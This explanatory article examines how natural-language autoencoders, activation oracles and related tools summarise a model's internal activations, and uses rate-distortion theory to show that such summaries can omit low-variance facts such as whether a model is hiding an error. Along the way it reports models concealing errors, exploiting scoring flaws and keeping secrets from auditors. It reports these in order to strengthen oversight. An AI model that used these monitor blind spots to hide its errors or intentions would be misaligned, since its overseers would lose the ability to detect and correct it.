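# What oversight loses when a model's internal states are summarized in natural language

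## Internal states and the texts written about them

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text, computes with long lists of numbers, and produces text that continues the input. The people who oversee a model, whether its developers or outside auditors, can easily read the input and output, but the numbers in between are much harder to read. These numbers can hold information that never reaches the output, such as a guess about who the user is or a correct answer that the model computed but did not give. Researchers have therefore trained other language models to describe the numbers in English. The descriptions are far easier to use than the numbers, but they are also far shorter, so they leave out some information, and an overseer who relies on them needs to know what is missing.

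### Tokens, layers and activations

Language models work on tokens, which are common words, fragments of rarer words and punctuation marks. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba that researchers in this field often study, has 151,643 ordinary tokens, according to the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024).

The model first looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each token in the text. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 28 of them in Qwen2.5-7B. Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information from the vectors of earlier tokens into the current token's vector, and a small neural network processes each token's vector separately. Both parts add their results to the vector rather than replacing it. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's vector into a score for every entry in the vocabulary and uses the scores to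 pick the next token. The model adds that token to the text and repeats the process.

The running sum that builds up over the layers is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gave the account of it that most later work follows. At any depth, the stream at a given token is the token's original vector plus everything the layers so far have added. The layers use the stream as a shared channel, which does no computing of its own. Whatever one layer writes there stays until another layer cancels it.

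Two observations in "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" explain why the residual stream is hard to translate into natural language. A single number in the stream has no fixed meaning, because rotating the stream's whole vector space, along with the weights that read from it and write to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. Many signals also have to share the same few thousand numbers, since halfway through a 50-layer model, the earlier layers contain roughly 100 times as many neurons as the stream has numbers.

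An activation, written h, is the residual stream at one layer and one token position. In Qwen2.5-7B it consists of 3,584 numbers. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) notes that the model's weights and the text up to that position completely determine h, and that randomness enters only later, when the model samples a token. Denamganaï also warns that h does not contain everything the rest of the computation depends on, because the next layer also uses activations at earlier positions. A single activation is also a small sample, since a 1,000-token conversation produces 28,000 of them in a 28-layer model, and a fact missing from one may be present in a neighbouring one.

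A single activation can contain information about words a model has not yet written. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it." The model's second line ended in "a starving rabbit". The activation at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, already contained information about the rabbit. The English descriptions that a second model produced from that activation repeatedly mentioned the rabbit, along with some phrases that appear nowhere in the prompt.

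The simplest instrument for reading an activation involves no English at all. A linear probe is a classifier that multiplies each number in h by a weight, adds up the products, and answers yes if the total passes a threshold:

$$w_1h_1 + w_2h_2 + \dots + w_dh_d + b > 0$$

Researchers fit a probe's weights using many activations for which they already know the right answer. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, used probes to compare the information a model holds internally with its output. They showed pictures to three models that accept both images and text, and asked for a one-word, yes-or-no answer on whether a certain object was present. On pictures of simple geometric scenes, probes on the residual stream also recovered nearly everything else, including the object's colour, size and material, the colours and number of the other objects, and how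 much visual noise the researchers had added. Only the object's position was difficult for the probes to recover.

A successful probe shows that information is available in the activation, but not that the model uses it, a distinction Fedzechkina and colleagues insist on. A probe is also limited to the property it was built for, so somebody has to think of the question beforehand and find labelled examples. Free text is appealing largely because it can, in principle, mention something nobody thought to ask about.

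### Written reasoning, explanations and renderings

An overseer may come across three kinds of text about what a model is doing. They can look much the same, but they relate to the model's computation in quite different ways.

The chain of thought is the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Each token becomes input to the model, so every later activation can depend on it, and changing a line of the reasoning may change the answer. The chain of thought is therefore part of how the model produces its answer, but it may be an incomplete record, and the model may not follow it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a failure they call "answer thrashing", in which Opus 4.6 worked through a problem in writing and reached 24 each time, but repeatedly gave 48 as its answer.

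An explanation, written Z, is a text that another model produces after the fact from an activation of the monitored model. Explanations come mainly from natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which pair a model that describes the activation with one that rebuilds it from the description, and from activation oracles, which answer questions about it. The monitored model never reads the explanation, so deleting it would not change the model's output. For this reason, Denamganaï treats explanations and chain of thought as different channels, even though the same questions apply to both.

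Researchers can make a text about a model's internal state affect the model. In the rhyme experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the explanation to replace the rabbit with a mouse, converted the original and edited texts back into vectors, and added the difference between the two to the model's activation at the line break. About half of the time, this changed the rhyme, and the second line ended in "mouse" or "house". The experiment is good evidence that the explanation had identified something the model was using. But the text affected the model only because the researchers intervened, which nobody does in ordinary monitoring.

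The last kind of text accompanies continuous reasoning, in which a model feeds vectors back into itself between steps instead of writing words. An overseer who wants to follow the reasoning needs a description of those vectors in English. This description explains the reasoning but plays no part in it, because the model continues from the vectors. Someone could rewrite every sentence of the description without changing the result. It is still easy to mistake for a chain of thought, since it arrives step by step and in the right order.

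So of the three, only the chain of thought can influence what the model does next. The model may act on a false statement in its chain of thought, whereas a false statement in an explanation or a rendering misleads only the reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that, because the monitored model does not write the explanation, an NLA might report honestly on a model that would itself have been dishonest if asked.

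### How many bits fit

A few lines of arithmetic give a rough estimate of how much smaller an explanation is than the activation it describes. Both are measured in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

A copy of the configuration file for the chat version of Qwen2.5-7B, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, lists 3,584 numbers per vector, 16 bits per number and room for 152,064 vocabulary entries. An activation therefore takes up

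$$3{,}584 \times 16 = 57{,}344 \text{ bits.}$$

Each token of an explanation picks out one of 152,064 possibilities, which is worth at most log₂(152,064), or about 17.2 bits. For an explanation of 150 tokens the ceiling is

$$150 \times 17.2 \approx 2{,}600 \text{ bits.}$$

The activation is about 22 times as large as the text, assuming a modest length of 150 tokens. The NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained can write up to nearly 500 tokens, which would raise the text's ceiling to about 8,600 bits and lower the ratio to just under seven.

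The figures for the internal state and the 150-token explanation are the maximum amounts of information each could hold, and both hold less than that. The figures therefore don't show that the explanation loses 95% of the information in the model's internal state.

A model's weights and the text so far determine its activation at the tenth token of a text, so the model can produce no more distinct activations there than there are ten-token texts. Identifying one of them takes at most 172 bits, though the vector occupies 57,344 bits. This limit grows with the text and reaches 57,344 bits at about 3,300 tokens, so it stops mattering in a long conversation, but there are other reasons to think that the nominal figure overstates how much information the vector holds.

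In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) tested how much text a single vector can hold. They froze a language model, placed one adjustable vector in front of its input, and tuned that vector separately for each passage until the model could reproduce the passage from it. For Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, the vector has 2,048 numbers and a nominal size of 32,768 bits, which by the arithmetic above would be enough for about 1,900 tokens. In practice, the model reproduced passages of up to 512 tokens at 99% accuracy. On passages from old books, the vector reduced the model's uncertainty by about 2,120 bits, or 6.5% of the vector's nominal size. The maximum length was shorter for strings of random words, at 316 tokens, but the reduction in bits was nearly the same, so the limit seems to depend on the amount of information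 rather than the length of the text.

The researchers had tuned these input vectors to hold as much as possible, which isn't how activations form in the middle of an ordinary run. The experiment also measured only what the model could recover, and the vectors may have held more in a form it could not use. The 6.5% figure therefore shouldn't be applied to Qwen's activations, but it makes it hard to treat 57,344 bits of storage as 57,344 bits of content.

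The text also holds less information than its maximum, because English is highly predictable and a token that a reader could have guessed carries little information. In *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026) cite Claude Shannon's estimate that a letter of printed English conveys about 1 bit out of a possible 4.8. They used a large language model to score how surprising each token was in 925 short stories, and found about 3.7 bits per token. At that rate, 150 tokens carry about 550 bits, roughly a fifth of the 2,600-bit maximum.

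Even this is approximate. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, found that text keeps getting more predictable as a passage goes on, out to around 10,000 characters, and that poetry carries more bits per character than web pages or encyclopedia articles. An explanation is short and clipped in style, so its rate could differ from that of a story. The amount of information also depends on what the reader already knows. Someone who has just read a conversation about trademark law learns almost nothing from an explanation that identifies trademark law as the topic, even if the same sentence would carry many bits for someone who hadn't read the conversation.

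The actual ratio between the content of an activation and the content of its explanation could therefore be larger or smaller than 22, but the difference may hardly matter for oversight. Overseers usually need only the answer, Y, to a safety question, such as whether the model is hiding an error. A yes-or-no answer contains at most one bit. An explanation could omit that bit even if it preserved nearly all of h, or include it while discarding almost everything else.

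An experiment by Denamganaï comes close to the second case. Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B answered multiple-choice questions with a hint in the prompt, and the overseer had to judge whether the hint had caused the answer. Rerunning each model without the hint showed whether it had. A linear probe could find this fact in the activation. The NLA explanations never mentioned the hint, and the monitors, which were programs that made the overseer's judgment from those explanations, could recover little of this fact. The fact takes only one bit and the explanations had room for hundreds, so lack of space can't explain the loss.

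An overseer therefore needs to know which information the text keeps and who chooses it. The monitored model chooses what to include in a chain of thought. The researcher chooses the labels for a linear probe, and the person questioning an activation oracle largely determines what its answer covers. With an NLA, no person makes this choice. Its training rewards wording that helps reconstruct the activation vector, so a hidden error appears in the text only if mentioning it helps with that reconstruction.

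## How an activation is turned into text

### The logit lens and patching

The oldest way to get words out of an activation is to treat the model as though it had already finished computing. The logit lens, which dates from 2020, takes h from a middle layer, skips the remaining layers, and applies the final step that normally scores every token in the vocabulary. Denamganaï writes it as

$$\mathrm{LL}_k(h) = \mathrm{top}_k\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h)\big)$$

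Here norm rescales the vector to a standard size, W_U is the model's table of weights for scoring tokens, and top_k keeps the k tokens with the highest scores. The method needs no training. It outputs a list of single tokens, 30 in Denamganaï's experiments.

The logit lens works only where a middle layer's vectors already resemble the last layer's. On the open model GPT-Neo-2.7B, it gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21, according to *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023). To address this, the tuned lens learns a correction for each layer that maps that layer's vectors onto the last layer's.

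A list of single tokens also splits up any concept that takes more than one token to write. In *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B a sentence about the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. To answer "event horizon", the model should first identify the object as a black hole. A newer relative of the logit lens found a trace of this at layer 24, but only as the eighth-ranked token, "black", which is also the first token of "black coffee".

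To get whole phrases, researchers put the vector inside a language model and have that model generate text. Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) set out the general method in *Patchscopes*. They run the monitored model on the original text and save h. They then run the same model, or a different one, on a new prompt containing a placeholder, such as the X in "Tell me facts about X". At a chosen layer they replace the placeholder's vector with h, and the model continues as though the placeholder were a word with h's meaning. When they read the last token of "Alexander the Great" at successive layers, the output went from Great Britain to the Great Depression before settling on Alexander the Great.

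In *SelfIE*, Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024) patched the activation into a prompt that asks the model to summarize a message, putting the activation in place of the message. They copied the vector into five placeholder positions. The copies add no information because all five positions hold the same representation, as *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) points out about its own version of the method.

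Chen and colleagues noticed that the model often kept writing after it had used up what the vector contained. Given an activation for Mount Everest, it might write that Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction, and the second half of that sentence could come from general knowledge. They therefore scored each token t_i of the output by how much the activation had raised its probability:

$$P(t_i \mid I, t_{<i}, h) - P(t_i \mid I, t_{<i})$$

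where I is the prompt and t_{<i} stands for the tokens written so far. A score near zero marks a token that the model would probably have written anyway.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge the same problem. Moving h into a new prompt keeps out everything else from the original text, but the layers after the patch can still add knowledge stored in their weights. Activation oracles and NLAs also have this problem because they use a full language model to generate the text.

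### Activation oracles

Patching relies on a model that has had no practice at reading activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained models to do it, building on LatentQA, an earlier method that researchers had tried only on narrow tasks. An oracle starts as a copy of the monitored model. Its prompt contains the number of the layer that the activations come from, one placeholder token for each activation, and a question in plain English, such as whether a film review is positive. Early in the oracle's own computation, the researchers add the activation h to the placeholder's vector r:

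$$r' = r + \lVert r\rVert\,\frac{h}{\lVert h\rVert}$$

The fraction scales h to length one, and the factor in front then scales it to match the length of the vector already there. Activations from any layer therefore arrive at a consistent size, and users don't have to calibrate anything. However, the oracle doesn't receive the original length of h.

The training is supervised, so every question needs a known answer. Karvonen and colleagues used about a million examples. In some, the monitored model had instructions to adopt a personality, such as a pirate's, and the oracle answered questions about that model's tone or behavior. A model that could see the instructions wrote the correct answers, according to Anthropic's summary of the work. Other examples turned seven existing classification datasets into yes-or-no questions. The rest asked the oracle to predict up to 20 tokens just before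 or just after the activations, a task that needs no labels and can use any text.

Nearly all of these answers come from the text around the activation. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the core limitation of supervised readers is that researchers can train them only on facts they can establish some other way, and must hope that the skill carries over to the rest.

It carried over to some extent. Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles on four auditing tasks, each built around a model that had learned or received something it would not reveal. The oracles were the best method, or tied for best, on three. In the Taboo task, a model gives hints about a secret word without stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses the model's internal states. The oracle lost on a task where the model decodes a hidden instruction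 and obeys it. The oracle beat the earlier internal methods by 59% to 52%, but prompting the model in ordinary text worked better than either. On identifying harmful fine-tuning, the oracle only matched an existing tool, at 2 points out of 5.

Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether an oracle could do more than recover the input text. They fine-tuned models on invented biographies, then took activations from a prompt that gave only a person's name. For the open models, the oracles got details such as the person's favorite food right about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for a reader with no training. This accuracy is low, but the prompt contained none of these details, so the oracles must have found some of them in the activations.

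A correct answer may still misrepresent the monitored model. Anthropic gives the example of a model that has picked up several clues about a user without concluding that the user is Irish. An oracle could infer this from the clues and report it as the model's belief. Oracles also give an answer when they are guessing, because they were never trained to express doubt.

### Natural language autoencoders

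An NLA needs neither questions nor known answers, because its training rewards reconstruction instead.

Anthropic's plain-language account of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), describes three copies of one model. The target model stays frozen and supplies the activations. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt that asks for four or five text snippets describing a vector, and the activation replaces one token in that prompt. The reconstructor reads the resulting explanation, but not the activation or the original text. It has only the layers up to the one the activation came from, and a learned linear map turns its vector at the last token into a reconstruction of the activation. For Gemma-3-27B, *NLA Models*, from the Hugging Face account kitft, lists a verbalizer with 27 billion parameters and a reconstructor with 19 billion, which is smaller because it lacks the later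 layers.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that an untrained copy of the language model wrote nonsense when used as the verbalizer, because it had never been given a middle-layer activation in place of an ordinary token. They therefore begin with a warm start. They cut off passages of text at random points, record the activation at the last token, and have Claude Opus 4.5 summarize each passage up to that point. The verbalizer learns to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary.

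Claude sees the passage but never the activation, so its summaries are guesses about what the activation contains. The prompt encourages this guessing by asking for the four or five features most useful to a language model for predicting the next words, with a final item about the end of the passage. One passage on Korean history broke off in the middle of the name "Joseon", and Claude's last item noted that the name needed completing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues admit that this prompt "deliberately leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases. The style of the summaries persists through the rest of training, and *How robust are natural language autoencoders* found that implausible content can persist too.

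After the warm start, the two models train together to reduce the average squared distance between each activation and its reconstruction:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(Z)\rVert^2$$

AR(Z) is the vector that the reconstructor produces from the explanation Z. Denamganaï points out that training rescales both vectors to length one before comparing them. The squared distance then depends only on the angle θ between them:

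$$\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(Z)\rVert^2 = 1 + 1 - 2\cos\theta = 2(1-\cos\theta)$$

Each training step has three parts:

1. The verbalizer writes several explanations for each activation in a batch.
2. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. Its inputs are the explanations, its targets are the original activations, and its weights shift slightly to reduce the error.
3. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, because it chooses words by sampling and the error can't flow back through those choices. Explanations that led to better reconstructions become more likely, and the others become less likely.

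Both models are updated on the same batch. Within each step, the verbalizer's update treats the reconstructor, which scores the explanations, as fixed. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used this method on Qwen3-8B, with eight explanations per activation and 500 rounds of training.

The loss does not require the explanation to be readable. In early experiments without the warm start, some runs collapsed into garbled text even as the reconstructions improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty from the verbalizer's reward, which becomes

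$$-\log\lVert h-\mathrm{AR}(Z)\rVert \;-\; \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathrm{AV}\,\Vert\,\mathrm{AV}_0\big)$$

AV is the current verbalizer, AV₀ is the verbalizer just after the warm start, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), it compares the two verbalizers' next-token probabilities, so training must balance better reconstruction against staying close to the original writing style. Writing quality still declined, and the logarithm may be partly responsible. Informal experiments without it produced more coherent text at the same reconstruction quality, though training was slower.

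Researchers report the quality of the reconstructions as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(Z)\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2}$$

The denominator is the error from always guessing the average activation, h̄. That strategy scores 0, and a perfect reconstruction scores 1. The warm start alone typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs reach 0.6 to 0.8. Because the formula squares distances, these scores can make reconstructions seem closer to the true activations than they are. At an FVE of 0.7, the squared error is 30% of what guessing the average would give, but the typical distance from the true activation is still √0.3, or about 55%, of the distance for that guess.

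FVE rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps. It is a poor measure for comparing NLAs of different models. The NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 had a lower FVE throughout training than those for two smaller Claude models, yet its explanations did best on four of five tests of whether they contained known information. That result is hard to interpret because the models themselves differ.

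Fraser-Taliente and colleagues credit Chalnev with independently developing a closely related method, Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles. Like theirs, it pairs a verbalizer with a reconstructor, gives them a supervised warm start, and trains them for reconstruction under a KL penalty. In 2023, Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt had already proposed a similar design, which they called a consistency lens.

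### Choices that limit what a reader can report

Some information is out of reach before a reader writes its first word, because of how its designers set it up.

| Reader | Activations per reading | Length of the vector | What directs the text | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | One | Discarded | Nothing | Ranked list of tokens |
| Patchscopes | Usually one | Kept, unless the user rescales it | The new prompt | Free text |
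| SelfIE | One, copied five times | Kept | A request for a summary | Free text |
| Activation oracle | One or many | Discarded | A question | An answer |
| NLA | One | Discarded | Training for reconstruction | Four or five snippets, under 500 tokens |

An NLA reads a single layer, and the choice of layer can determine whether its explanations include the most important fact. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to exploit errors in the model that scored its answers. At a layer just before the midpoint, the explanations mentioned those scoring errors. Two-thirds of the way through the model, they often mentioned the specific habits that resulted, but not the reason for them.

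The token position matters just as much. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 used a tool rigged to return 492 for a sum whose answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA explanations referred to deception at the token where the model gave its answer but not at earlier tokens, so an overseer who sampled the activation slightly earlier would have missed it. Oracles can take many positions as input at once, which reduces this risk, although Karvonen and colleagues found that a single position sometimes worked better in the Taboo task.

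The importance of the vector's length is less clear. Gemma-3-27B occasionally produces activations far longer than usual, and an NLA cannot convey the difference because the verbalizer receives every vector at the same length.

A useful side effect of the 500-token limit is that the verbalizer can't help the reconstructor by copying the whole training passage, which is longer than that, though it does sometimes quote sentences from it. The limit may not exclude much information. In *NLA explanations can be shortened*, a length penalty made the explanations from NLAs for Qwen3-8B about 40% shorter, with a fairly small drop in FVE.

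An oracle takes a question along with the activation, which lets an overseer ask about a particular fact, but the question also suggests an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues discuss an early version of Opus 4.6 that replied in Russian to an English prompt. An oracle asked whether the model took the user for a Russian speaker could have guessed yes from the question alone. The NLA had no such cue, so its references to Russian are better evidence. Rephrasing the question also moved the scores of the oracles that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained by as much as 10% in either direction. An NLA avoids these problems because it takes no question, but this also means the overseer can't ask about a fact that its explanation leaves out.

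### Reading one explanation closely

In the rabbit couplet example, the NLA's verbalizer turned the activation at the line break after "grab it" into five paragraphs, each with a heading.

| Heading in the explanation | Main content | Comparison with the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| "Limerick/poem structure with humorous punchline pattern" | A comic verse about an animal, probably a rabbit | It is a verse, but a couplet; no rabbit appears yet |
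| "Informal, playful poetry collection format" | A header, "Foolish poetry!", and a line about quickly grabbing a carrot | The header is invented; the line is close to the real one |
| "Fragmentary amateur content with varied topics" | A request for help with rhymes, and a line about a white jacket | Both are invented |
| "Recognizable joke template" | The line about the carrot is the second of two | It is the first of two |
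| "Final token "rabbit" followed by newline" | The next line will explain that he was a rabbit | The last word is "it" |

The explanation's layout comes from the warm start, where Claude was instructed to give four or five features, with the last about the end of the passage. The explanation has five paragraphs, and the last describes the final token. The same instructions encouraged words such as "often" and "typically" wherever the model might be uncertain. The word "likely" in the description of a rhyme may therefore reflect a habit of style rather than how strongly the model favored that rhyme.

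The general subject is right in all five paragraphs, but many of the details are wrong. Anthropic uses the white jacket as an example of an invented detail. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise readers to look for recurring themes and give little weight to single claims. The rabbit meets that standard because it appears in all five paragraphs, and it is not in the prompt. A capable language model could have guessed the rabbit from a carrot and the sound of "grab it", but the experiment that replaced the rabbit with a mouse is evidence that the monitored model was using it.

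The last paragraph contains a subtler error. It includes the right word, "rabbit", but places it in the existing text, just before the line break, when the model was only planning to write it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could recognize the plan because they had the prompt and could see that "rabbit" wasn't in it. Someone with only the explanation would have concluded that the poem had already mentioned a rabbit.

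## How much a short text must lose, and what it loses first

Even a perfect verbalizer would lose something, because it has to describe thousands of numbers in a few hundred bits of text. Rate-distortion theory, a branch of information theory, gives the smallest possible error for a description of a given length. In some cases it also shows which parts of the original the best description leaves out.

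### Rate and distortion

The theory goes back to the last part of Claude Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948). An exact description of a continuously varying quantity takes infinitely many bits, but Shannon thought people only need a copy that is close enough. He measured closeness with a distance function, which scores how bad it is to receive one message when the source produced another. The distortion, D, is the average of this score over everything the source might produce.

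Squared error is the usual distance function, but Shannon listed others. One weights errors at some frequencies of a signal more heavily than at others, and another, for speech, counts the words a listener misunderstands. These measures can disagree widely. In *Elements of Information Theory*, Cover and Thomas (1991) give the example of a speech recording shifted slightly in time, which has a large squared error but sounds almost the same to a listener.

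For an activation h and its reconstruction ĥ, the smallest number of bits that keeps the average error at or below D is

$$R(D) = \min_{p(\hat h\mid h)\,:\;\mathbb{E}\,d(h,\hat h)\,\le\, D} I(h;\hat h)$$

Here d is the distance function, and I(h;ĥ) is the mutual information between the two vectors, the average number of bits of information that one provides about the other. The minimum is over every rule for producing ĥ from h, including randomized ones. Shannon proved that codes with R(D) bits can come as close as desired to an error of D, and that codes with fewer bits can't. Shannon (1959), in *Coding Theorems for a Discrete Source With a Fidelity Criterion*, called R(D) the "equivalent rate" of the source, because a source whose user tolerates an error of D behaves like one that produces only R(D) bits. The nominal 57,344 bits of a Qwen2.5-7B activation therefore matter less to an overseer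 than how much error the overseer can accept and how they measure it.

Few sources have a simple formula for R(D). The best-known exception is a Gaussian source, whose values follow a bell curve. If its variance (the average squared distance from the mean) is σ² and the error measure is squared error, then

$$R(D) = \tfrac12\log_2\frac{\sigma^2}{D}\quad\text{for } D\le\sigma^2$$

and the rate is zero for any larger D, because always guessing the mean already gives an error of σ². Each extra bit divides the remaining squared error by four.

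### How the best code divides its bits

An activation has thousands of components, so a code has to divide its bits among them. Suppose the components are independent and Gaussian, with different variances, and the code should minimize the total squared error. Each bit removes three quarters of the remaining error in the component it describes, so it reduces the total most where that error is largest. The best code therefore starts with the component that has the largest variance. Once the error there has fallen to the level of the next largest component, the code divides further bits between the two, and it adds the remaining components in the same way.

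The result is a single error level, λ, that applies to every component the code describes:

$$R_i = \max\Big(0,\ \tfrac12\log_2\frac{\sigma_i^2}{\lambda}\Big),\qquad D_i = \min(\lambda,\ \sigma_i^2)$$

Cover and Thomas call this reverse water-filling. The variances are like columns of different heights standing in water of depth λ, and only the columns that rise above the surface receive bits. If the components are correlated, the same rule applies after rotating the vector to axes along which they are uncorrelated.

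A toy activation with three components, each averaging zero, shows how this can affect oversight. The first component tracks the conversation's topic and has a variance of 16. The second tracks the tone and has a variance of 4. The third, with a variance of 0.25, is positive when the model is hiding an error and negative when it isn't. The permitted error per component is 1.

| Component | Variance | Bits | Remaining error |
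|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | 16 | 2 | 1 |
| Tone | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Concealment | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Total | 20.25 | 3 | 2.25 |

The fraction of variance explained is

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{2.25}{20.25} \approx 0.89$$

This is higher than the 0.6 to 0.8 that the NLAs of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reached. Yet the reconstruction always sets the concealment component to zero. The topic and tone are independent of that component, so someone who has only the reconstruction can do no better than chance at telling whether the model is hiding an error.

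A somewhat longer description would still omit the concealment component, which gets no bits until λ falls below 0.25. By then the code already uses three bits for the topic and two for the tone, and FVE has passed 0.96.

A different code could answer the question with a single bit that reports the sign of the concealment component. According to Cover and Thomas, reporting only the sign of a Gaussian quantity leaves about 36% of its variance as error. The total error would therefore fall only from 20.25 to about 20.09, for an FVE of 0.008. The description is almost worthless as a reconstruction, although it gives the overseer exactly the information they wanted.

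The two codes differ so much because variance measures how much a component varies across texts, not how strongly it affects the model's behavior or how much an overseer cares about it. The concealment component accounts for only 1.2% of the total variance here. An NLA with an FVE of 0.8 leaves 20% of the variance unexplained, enough for sixteen components of that size. Denamganaï found that explanations omitted a hint that a linear probe could detect. Low variance is one possible reason for that omission.

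### Scoring the answer instead of the vector

Weighting some squared errors more heavily, as Shannon did with frequencies, can preserve the concealment component. If errors in concealment counted 64 times as much, the component would have an effective variance of 16 and receive two bits, like the topic. But setting such a weight requires knowing which direction in the activation carries the information.

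A more direct approach is to score the description by how well a reader can recover the answer, Y, and to ignore the vector. The encoder then has an awkward job, because it must describe something it can't see. It has only h, which may be an imperfect guide to Y. Roland Dobrushin and Boris Tsybakov introduced this problem, known as indirect or remote source coding, according to *Shannon Bounds for Quadratic Rate-Distortion Problems* (2024). The smallest sufficient rate is

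$$R(D) = \min_{p(\hat y\mid h)\,:\;\mathbb{E}\,d(Y,\hat Y)\,\le\, D} I(h;\hat Y)$$

The bits still describe h, since that is all the encoder has, but the error now concerns Y.

Toby Berger, who wrote a standard book on rate-distortion theory, showed how to turn this back into an ordinary compression problem. The trick is to replace the distance between Y and a guess ŷ, which the encoder can't compute, with its expected value given the activation:

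$$\bar d(h,\hat y) = \mathbb{E}\big[d(Y,\hat y)\mid h\big]$$

Shannon's theorem then applies directly, with h as the source and this new distance as the error measure, as *Reliable Remote Inference from Unreliable Components* (2026) shows in its proof. Under squared error the problem becomes simpler still. With V = E[Y | h] for the best estimate of Y from the activation, the total error splits into two parts:

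$$\mathbb{E}(Y-\hat Y)^2 = \mathbb{E}(Y-V)^2 + \mathbb{E}(V-\hat Y)^2$$

The encoder can't affect the first part, which is the error in its own best estimate. It can only transmit that estimate accurately. If Y is 1 when the model is hiding an error and 0 when it isn't, V is the probability, given the activation, that the model is hiding one. The ideal text for this question would state that probability and omit everything else in the vector.

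*The Rate-Distortion Risk in Estimation from Compressed Data* (2016) calls this strategy "estimate-and-compress" and contrasts it with "compress-and-estimate", in which someone compresses the data for general use and others later try to answer questions from the result. Estimate-and-compress is optimal, but only if the question is known before compression. That condition holds for an activation oracle but not for an NLA's verbalizer.

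Even when a text is scored by the answers it supports, it can omit a rare fact and still meet the standard. Suppose the model hides an error in 1% of conversations and the overseer tolerates wrong answers 1% of the time. A text that always reports no hidden error meets this standard, and it takes no bits because it is the same every time. Cover and Thomas give the general rule for yes-or-no sources: no bits are needed whenever the permitted error rate is at least as high as the frequency of the rarer answer. Shannon (1959) offers a remedy by allowing a different penalty for each kind of mistake. If the penalty is 100 for missing a hidden error and 1 for a false alarm, the average penalty is 1 for always answering "no" and 0.99 for always answering "yes". To get the average well below that, the text has to contain some information about the particular conversation.

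### The information bottleneck

Most work on relevance in compression starts from Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), *The information bottleneck method*. They objected that rate-distortion theory requires a distance function to be chosen first but gives no guidance in choosing it, although the choice determines which features of the signal survive. An arbitrary distance function, they wrote, is "an arbitrary feature selection". Their main example was speech. A transcript contains orders of magnitude less information than the sound wave but preserves all the information about the words. It would be a poor summary for someone who wants to identify the speaker.

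Tishby and colleagues therefore let a second variable define what is relevant. In the notation used here, the method chooses the rule for writing Z from h that minimizes

$$I(Z;h) - \beta\, I(Z;Y)$$

The first term is the number of bits the text carries about the activation, and the second is the number it carries about the safety question, multiplied by a weight β. At β = 0, the best solution is to write the same text for every activation. As β grows, the text can become more detailed, but only detail that helps predict Y can improve the objective.

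This objective yields a distance function, although Tishby and colleagues didn't put one in. It is the KL divergence between the probabilities for Y given the activation and the probabilities for Y given the text. Two activations that imply the same probabilities for Y can therefore share a text without loss, however far apart they are as vectors. In the toy example, all activations with a positive concealment component would get one text, and all those with a negative one would get another.

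The information bottleneck is a form of indirect source coding, as Zaidi, Estella Aguerri and Shamai (2020), in *On the Information Bottleneck Problems*, explain. The reader reports a probability for each possible answer, and the error measure is logarithmic loss, which penalizes giving a low probability to the true one. Zaidi and colleagues also review the case where h and Y are both Gaussian, which makes the contrast with reverse water-filling especially clear. For independent components, what matters is the share of a component's variance that remains once Y is known:

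$$r_i = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(h_i\mid Y)}{\mathrm{Var}(h_i)}$$

A component enters the description only when β exceeds 1/(1 − r_i), so components with the smallest r_i enter first. Suppose Y is now the degree of concealment, and knowing it reduces the variance of the concealment component from 0.25 to 0.0625. Then r is 0.0625/0.25 = 0.25, and the component enters at β = 1.33. Knowing Y doesn't reduce the variance of the topic or tone components, so their r is 1 and they never enter. A component's size doesn't affect when it enters, because rescaling it leaves r unchanged.

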